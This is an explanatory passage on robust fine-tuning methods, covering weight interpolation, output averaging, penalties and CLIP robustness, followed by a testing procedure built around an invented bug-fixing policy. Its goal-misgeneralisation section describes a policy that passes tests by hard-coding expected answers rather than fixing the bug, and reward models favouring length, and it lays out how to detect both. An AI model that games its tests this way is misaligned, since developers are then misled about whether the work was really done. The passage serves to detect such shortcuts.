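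Lin and colleagues analysed a simplified version with three classes. Under shift, each spurious feature has probability p of losing its link to the true class and indicating one of the three classes at random. With little noise and unlimited training data, each feature a model uses effectively counts as one vote for a class.

Take a model with two reliable features and three spurious ones. A spurious feature votes for a particular wrong class with probability p/3. The model is wrong if all three vote for the same wrong class, which has probability 2(p/3)³. If they split two to one between the wrong classes, which has probability 6(p/3)³, the right class ties with one of them and the model is wrong half the time. The total error is

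2(p/3)³ + ½ · 6(p/3)³ = 5p³/27

or 13.5 per cent at p = 0.9. Averaging this model with another of the same kind, with no features in common, gives four reliable votes against six spurious ones. The error falls to 2p⁵/81 + 17p⁶/729, or 2.7 per cent.

The paper's formula for the single model's error is p³/9, which gives 8.1 per cent. This appears to be a mistake, because the paper's simulation gave 13.4 per cent, close to the result of counting votes. The higher figure strengthens the case for averaging.

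The theory also suggests that averaging two models' weights should beat averaging their outputs when the models mainly share reliable features. Averaging outputs makes a shared feature count twice as much as an unshared one, while averaging weights makes it count four times as much. In a simulation where the models shared four reliable features and one spurious one, averaging weights gave 99.9 per cent accuracy and averaging outputs gave 98.9 per cent. If the models mainly shared spurious features, the extra emphasis would be harmful.

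The theory makes strong assumptions. It assumes that features are entirely separate, that every model weights the features it uses equally, and that both models are fitted to the same training distribution. Zero-shot CLIP, however, has not been fitted to ImageNet. The theory also assumes that spurious features break independently, but a real shift can break many at once, as when sketches remove colour, texture and background together.

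To test the idea, Lin and colleagues added 32 coloured patches to pictures of handwritten digits. In training, the colour of every patch identified the digit. When each patch had a 70 per cent chance of taking a random colour in testing, two separately trained networks scored 71.1 and 71.8 per cent, and averaging their outputs raised the score to 78.6. When all the patches in a picture shared one colour, and so provided only one misleading cue, averaging gained nothing. This supports the explanation of why averaging outputs helps, but they did not test weight averaging on these pictures because they had no suitable pretrained model.

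Averaging also works badly if one model is much weaker or much more confident than the other. In Lin and colleagues' theory, averaging with a model that has no reliable features can be worse than using the better model alone, which fits PaliGemma's result. On ImageNet-A, fine-tuned CLIP was only 37 per cent accurate but gave its answers an average probability of more than 70 per cent. They reduced this overconfidence with label smoothing, which gives the correct class less than the full probability in training, and Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. After interpolation, average accuracy on the variants was 64.9 per cent, compared with 63.0 for ordinary WiSE-FT.

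The two methods also improved the fine-tuned model itself, from 53.8 to 56.6, so the gain may not have come from better-balanced confidence. Dividing the ordinary fine-tuned model's weights by a constant before averaging worked nearly as well.

This overconfidence seems to conflict with the earlier finding that the zero-shot model is more confident under shift. Wortsman and colleagues trained only the final layer before measuring confidence, which may explain the difference. They also measured confidence as the gap between scores rather than the probability of the top answer.

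### What the low-loss path contributes

A low-loss path between two models makes it possible to average their weights, but similar gains can occur without one. Wortsman and colleagues averaged the outputs of zero-shot CLIP and EfficientNet-L2, a separately trained image network. EfficientNet-L2 alone scored 88.3 per cent on ImageNet and 71.5 on the variants. Weighting the two equally produced 87.4 and 78.8, and giving EfficientNet-L2 three-quarters of the weight produced 88.6 and 76.5. The networks' weights cannot be averaged because their architectures differ, so the benefit must come from combining their predictions.

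Weight averaging can approximate this if fine-tuning changes the network only slightly. Suppose the outputs change in a straight line with the weights:

f(θ) = f(θ₀) + ∇f(θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Putting the averaged weights into this equation gives exactly (1 − α)f(θ₀) + αf(θ₁), the weighted average of the two models' outputs. The approximation is less reliable for larger weight changes, which may be why interpolation failed for a CLIP ResNet-50 that had been damaged by fine-tuning with SGD.

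The Llama reward model also collapsed on only part of the path. At α = 0.75, it scored 69.2 per cent on UltraFeedback, above the mix (about 64), while at α = 0.5 it fell below the mix. Failure at one value of α therefore does not rule out values closer to the fine-tuned model.

### Outputs, hidden states and weights

The strongest evidence for close behaviour comes from the digit experiment on reinforcement learning, where KL distance between outputs predicted forgetting much better than distance between weights did. Distance between hidden states predicted forgetting little better than distance between weights, so the experiment supports keeping outputs close but not hidden states.

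Other results give less support to the explanation based on outputs. In ImageNet-RIB, a weight penalty preserved far more of CLIP's accuracy than an output penalty did, although both runs used the damaging optimizer. For reward models, ANCHOR's hidden-state penalty did better on one of the two new datasets, and L2-SP's weight penalty did better on the other. ANCHOR was best or tied in 41 of its 60 main comparisons with other weak-to-strong methods.

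Crabbé and colleagues found that in many robust CLIP models, a few numbers in the image embedding are far larger than the rest, which may be a sign of robustness. They measured this with kurtosis, the average fourth power of each number's distance from the mean in standard deviations, which is about 3 for a normal distribution. Kurtosis was well above 3 in most robust zero-shot models and about 3 in the non-robust ones. Fine-tuning lowered it, and along the path between zero-shot and fine-tuned weights it closely followed effective robustness.

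However, robustness may not depend on preserving these outliers. Fine-tuned CLIP models kept significant effective robustness after losing them, and many other properties probably also change steadily along the path. Crabbé and colleagues also counted how many recognisable concepts each model's features represented. Robust CLIP models represented many, but so did non-robust ones trained on ImageNet captions, so representing many concepts is not enough to make a model robust.

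### Three meanings of preservation

"General preservation" can mean three different things. For a robot that has learned to wipe a whiteboard, they would be:

- **Keeping old abilities:** the robot can still do other tasks it learned in pretraining, such as putting a plate in a rack.
- **Transferring abilities to the new task:** it can wipe a whiteboard in a room that was not in the demonstrations.
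- **Keeping an intended goal:** it still tries to remove the writing, rather than just moving the eraser back and forth.

A fine-tuning method that succeeds at one goal may not succeed at another. For instance, replaying old examples during fine-tuning helped image classifiers and robot policies keep old abilities more reliably than it improved their performance on the new task under shift.

The explanations also cover different outcomes. Existing ability mainly concerns old skills, while complementary errors can improve accuracy on the new task even if neither model could do it well alone. Neither explanation implies that a model keeps an intended goal. If one CoinRun agent seeks the coin and another runs to the end of the level, averaging them compromises between two goals, and the result may depend on α and on how strongly each agent prefers its actions. If both run to the end, they rely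 on the same misleading cue, so averaging them can't cancel it out.

### Which explanations depend on CLIP

A low-loss path is easier to find when a model already produces usable outputs before fine-tuning, an advantage CLIP shares with generative language models and many robot policies. CLIP also has a more specific advantage, because it learned to recognise sketches from web images, but this is little evidence about models trained on other data. Outlier features also occur in language models, but Crabbé and colleagues linked them to robustness only for ImageNet shifts.

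Complementary errors could arise in almost any kind of model, but how much they help depends on the type of output. With many classes, two models can choose different wrong answers and still produce a correct average. A reward model choosing between two responses has only one wrong answer. If two reward models both score the worse response higher, their average does too. Averaging scores can therefore rank a pair correctly only when at least one model already does, which may be one reason why averaging reward models gained so little on fixed pairs.

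Errors in robot movements can cancel in another way. If one policy would place a gripper two centimetres too far left and another two centimetres too far right, their average is correct. But if one policy would steer safely left around an obstacle and the other safely right, their average would hit it.

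## How to test a method on a new model and shift

The explanations for why robust fine-tuning works aren't precise enough to predict how a method will perform on a new model and shift, so developers have to test it themselves.

Suppose a company uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to fix bugs in Python projects. The model reads a bug report and a failing test, edits the code, and earns a reward if the test then passes. The company wants to know whether weight interpolation or a penalty would help the model fix bugs in other programming languages. The company and its results are invented, but figures from real experiments appear with their sources.

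### 1. Measure the pretrained model

The company runs the pretrained model on Java bugs, in the output format the fine-tuned policy will use, and the model fixes 25 per cent of them. The company also measures skills the model already has, such as answering questions about code.

A model can score low because of the prompt or the required answer format, even if it is able to fix the bugs. For example, a model that describes the right fix in words scores zero if the scoring program accepts only edited files. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, a low score with an unsuitable prompt is weak evidence of what the model could do with a better one. The company should try several prompts on bugs that it will not use for the final score.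 It may use different prompts for different models but should score them all by the same rules.

For a reward model, the nearest equivalent is the score of a new output layer trained on the frozen network.

### 2. Tune plain fine-tuning

The company tries learning rates across at least a hundredfold range, saves the policy at regular intervals and keeps the best version. If it plans to use Java bugs to choose α, it should also use them to choose the baseline's learning rate and stopping point. Otherwise, only interpolation benefits from the shifted data. Each method should also get a similar number of attempts.

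Reinforcement learning often already includes a KL penalty, so a "plain" baseline could mean training with or without it. The company should run both versions, with the penalty at its usual strength where it is included.

### 3. Trace the interpolation path

Next, the company averages the pretrained and fine-tuned weights at several values of α, including some close to 1, the only values at which a few robot policies improved. The table shows the percentage of Java bugs fixed in two invented outcomes. As before, the mix is the expected score from choosing at random between the two models.

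| α | Mix | Good path | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 30 | 38 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 51 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 58 | 22 |
| 0.9 | 43 | 53 | 47 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 45 | 45 | 45 |

In the third column, the company would choose α = 0.75. In the last column, the averaged policy falls far below the mix, so loss is high midway between the two models. The company should then check for a mismatched output layer and try a gentler fine-tuning run before giving up on interpolation.

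Early stopping is not a substitute for this step. Yadav and colleagues found that the direction in which a robot policy's weights moved kept changing from one 100-step stretch of training to the next, so the straight line between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights contains policies that training never passed through.

### 4. Add two penalties

The test should include two penalties, one on the weights, such as L2-SP, and one on outputs or hidden states. Running both helps to show whether the weights or the behaviour need to stay close to the pretrained model's. The strengths tried should be a factor of ten apart, ranging from one that gives nearly the same result as plain fine-tuning to one that clearly limits learning. If the best strength is at either end of the range, a better one may lie outside it.

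The prompts used to compute an output penalty count as training data. If they include Rust bugs, Rust is no longer an untouched test.

### 5. Tune on one shift and report on others

The company makes all its choices on Java, then runs the chosen versions once on the other shifts. For the bug-fixing policy, the five sources of shift that Wibowo and colleagues distinguish might be:

- **Starting point:** projects written in Rust.
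- **Observation:** bug reports with the error log cut short.
- **How the policy runs:** a compressed version of the model, with its weights stored at lower precision.
- **How the environment responds:** a different tool for building the software.
- **Reward:** a stricter standard for an acceptable fix.

Wibowo and colleagues recommend limiting any claim of robustness to the changes tested. None of the studies they selected for comparison tested a change in observation or in how the policy runs. A company that plans to deploy a compressed policy should therefore test the compressed version.

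### 6. Repeat with other seeds and a second model

Training each method with at least three random seeds shows how much the result depends on chance in training, but not how much it depends on the choice of test questions. In Le and colleagues' reward-model experiments, the standard deviation across three seeds was never more than 0.8 points. But the HelpSteer3 test set has only 915 pairs, which alone gives a margin of error of about 2.8 points either way at 75 per cent accuracy. Error bars based only on seeds would therefore leave out most of the uncertainty.

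The second pretrained model should come from a different family. When Le and colleagues trained on HelpSteer3, early stopping helped the Llama student on both new datasets but lowered Qwen's accuracy by 3.1 points on Anthropic Helpful and 0.8 on UltraFeedback. A developer who had tested only Llama would have recommended early stopping. Such checks take computing time. The experiments Le and colleagues reported took about 2,400 GPU-hours in total.

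### How many trials

Suppose the plain policy fixes 45 per cent of Rust bugs and the interpolated one 60 per cent. The company wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference this large (the test's power), and accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. The number of trials per method is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. With p₁ = 0.60 and p₂ = 0.45:

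n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.0225 ≈ 170

Smaller differences take many more trials to detect. Distinguishing a 60 per cent success rate from a 70 per cent one takes about 356 trials per policy, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning. Confirming the 2-point gain at α = 0.9 on the collapsed path would take about 9,700.

Robot studies often use fewer trials than this. With ten trials per method, as in the real-robot tests of RETAIN, the chance of detecting a 15-point difference is only about one in ten. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a team at the Toyota Research Institute that ran 50 trials per task, policy and condition on real robots and 200 in simulation. With 50 trials, the chance of detecting the same difference is about one in three, while 200 trials would be enough.

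Testing both policies on the same bugs can reduce the number needed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating the difference between two models question by question. Suppose only the interpolated policy fixes 20 per cent of the bugs, only the plain one fixes 5 per cent, and they both succeed or both fail on the rest. The difference is still 15 points, but now

n = 7.84 × (0.20 + 0.05 − 0.15²) / 0.15² ≈ 80

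Repeated attempts at the same bug do not count as separate trials in these formulas. If the company makes five attempts at each bug and the correlation between attempts is 0.5, the unpaired requirement rises by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3, to 510 attempts on 102 bugs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) has a similar problem because it uses several paraphrases of each question, so it resamples whole questions to estimate uncertainty. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small, which would make the true standard errors 1.7 to 2.5 times those reported.

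Comparing several methods raises the risk of a false alarm. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can correct for this with Holm's method. With five comparisons, the strongest result must pass at the 1 per cent level instead of the 5 per cent level, which raises the number of trials needed from 170 to about 250.

A company can't safely check the results every day and stop as soon as the difference looks significant, because each check is another chance of a false alarm. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a statistical test for robot policies that allows repeated checks. It also accepts partial-credit scores, which provide more information per trial than pass/fail scores. But partial credit for passing the given test could reward a policy that never fixed the bug.

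The company must also decide which kind of accuracy to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. The company will meet new bugs after deployment, so it needs the second, even though that estimate has wider error bars.

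### Separate the goal from an easy substitute

Suppose a function should sort any list of dates, and the failing test checks one list. The policy can repair the sorting, or it can add a line that returns the expected answer for that list. Both edits pass the test and earn the same reward, so the pass rate can't reveal which of them the policy has learned to make. As in CoinRun, the two goals have to come apart:

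1. Collect bugs with an incomplete test like this one, and write hidden tests that only a real fix passes.
2. Make a second version of each bug in which the policy sees the complete tests, so the shortcut no longer works.
3. Run the pretrained, plain and robustly fine-tuned policies on both versions.
4. Count real fixes, shortcuts and other failures separately.

The second version measures ability. If a policy fixes 60 per cent of the bugs when it sees the complete tests but only 25 per cent when it sees the incomplete ones, a lack of skill cannot explain the difference.

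A genuine but faulty attempt at a repair also fails the hidden tests, so someone has to read the edits to distinguish it from a shortcut. If a language model sorts the edits, people should check a sample of its decisions. The company can also deliberately train one policy to take shortcuts and confirm that the test catches it.

Reward models often use length as a substitute for quality. Le and colleagues report that the preferred response is the longer one in 59 per cent of Anthropic Helpful pairs. A rule that always picked the longer response would therefore score about 59 per cent, well above the 54.4 per cent of their ordinary Llama student trained on HelpSteer3. A reward model that judged quality correctly 59 per cent of the time, whatever the length, would get the same score. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs where the preferred response is longer and pairs where it is shorter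 would distinguish the two, because the rule would score 100 per cent on the first group and 0 on the second, while the reward model would score 59 per cent on both.

Published guidance is less helpful for this part of the procedure. The document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science excludes tests of how a model tends to behave. Even for ordinary benchmarks, consistent practices are only beginning to emerge, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 request for comments on draft guidance.

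### Reading the results

All numbers in this table are invented. Arrows go from the tuned plain policy's result to the robustly fine-tuned policy's result, both in per cent, unless a row gives another comparison.

| Pattern | Example | Reading | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old skills kept, no transfer | Old skills 70 → 79, Rust 45 → 45 | The method reduces forgetting but does not make the new skill more robust | Use it only if the old skills matter |
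| Transfer at the cost of the new task | Rust 45 → 60, Python 64 → 50 | The policy has stayed too close to the pretrained model to learn the task fully | Raise α or weaken the penalty |
| Gain on one model only | Rust +15 on one model, −2 on another | The result may depend on the first model's pretraining or on how well each baseline was tuned | Check the second model's path and baseline, then try a third model |
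| Gain disappears after tuning | Rust 45 → 60 against the first baseline, 59 → 60 against the tuned one | Ordinary fine-tuning had changed the model too much | Use the tuned baseline |
| Capability kept with the wrong goal | Real fixes: 60 with complete tests, 25 with incomplete ones; shortcuts: 45 | The policy can fix the bugs but often takes the shortcut | Change the reward or the training tasks |
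| Fewer shortcuts, less capability | Shortcuts 40 → 15, real fixes 45 → 45, other failures 15 → 40 | The method has stopped some shortcuts without producing more fixes | Do not count this as a better goal |

If no weaker setting keeps the Rust gain without the Python loss, the right choice depends on how many of the company's bugs are in each language. Gaining 15 points on Rust and losing 14 on Python fixes more bugs overall only if Rust makes up more than about 48 per cent of the bugs.

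When a policy takes shortcuts, it also helps to check how often the pretrained model takes them on the same bugs. If the pretrained model rarely does, a stronger penalty or a lower α might help. If it does so just as often, keeping the policy closer to it would preserve the problem.

Showing that a model has kept its old skills takes more than finding no statistically significant loss, because a small test can miss a real one. The company should decide beforehand how large a loss it would accept. If the pretrained model answers about 80 per cent of the old questions correctly, ruling out a loss of more than 3 points requires about 2,200 questions per model, with 80 per cent power and a one-sided 5 per cent significance level. About 700 questions are enough if both models answer the same ones and only one model is right on 10 per cent of them.
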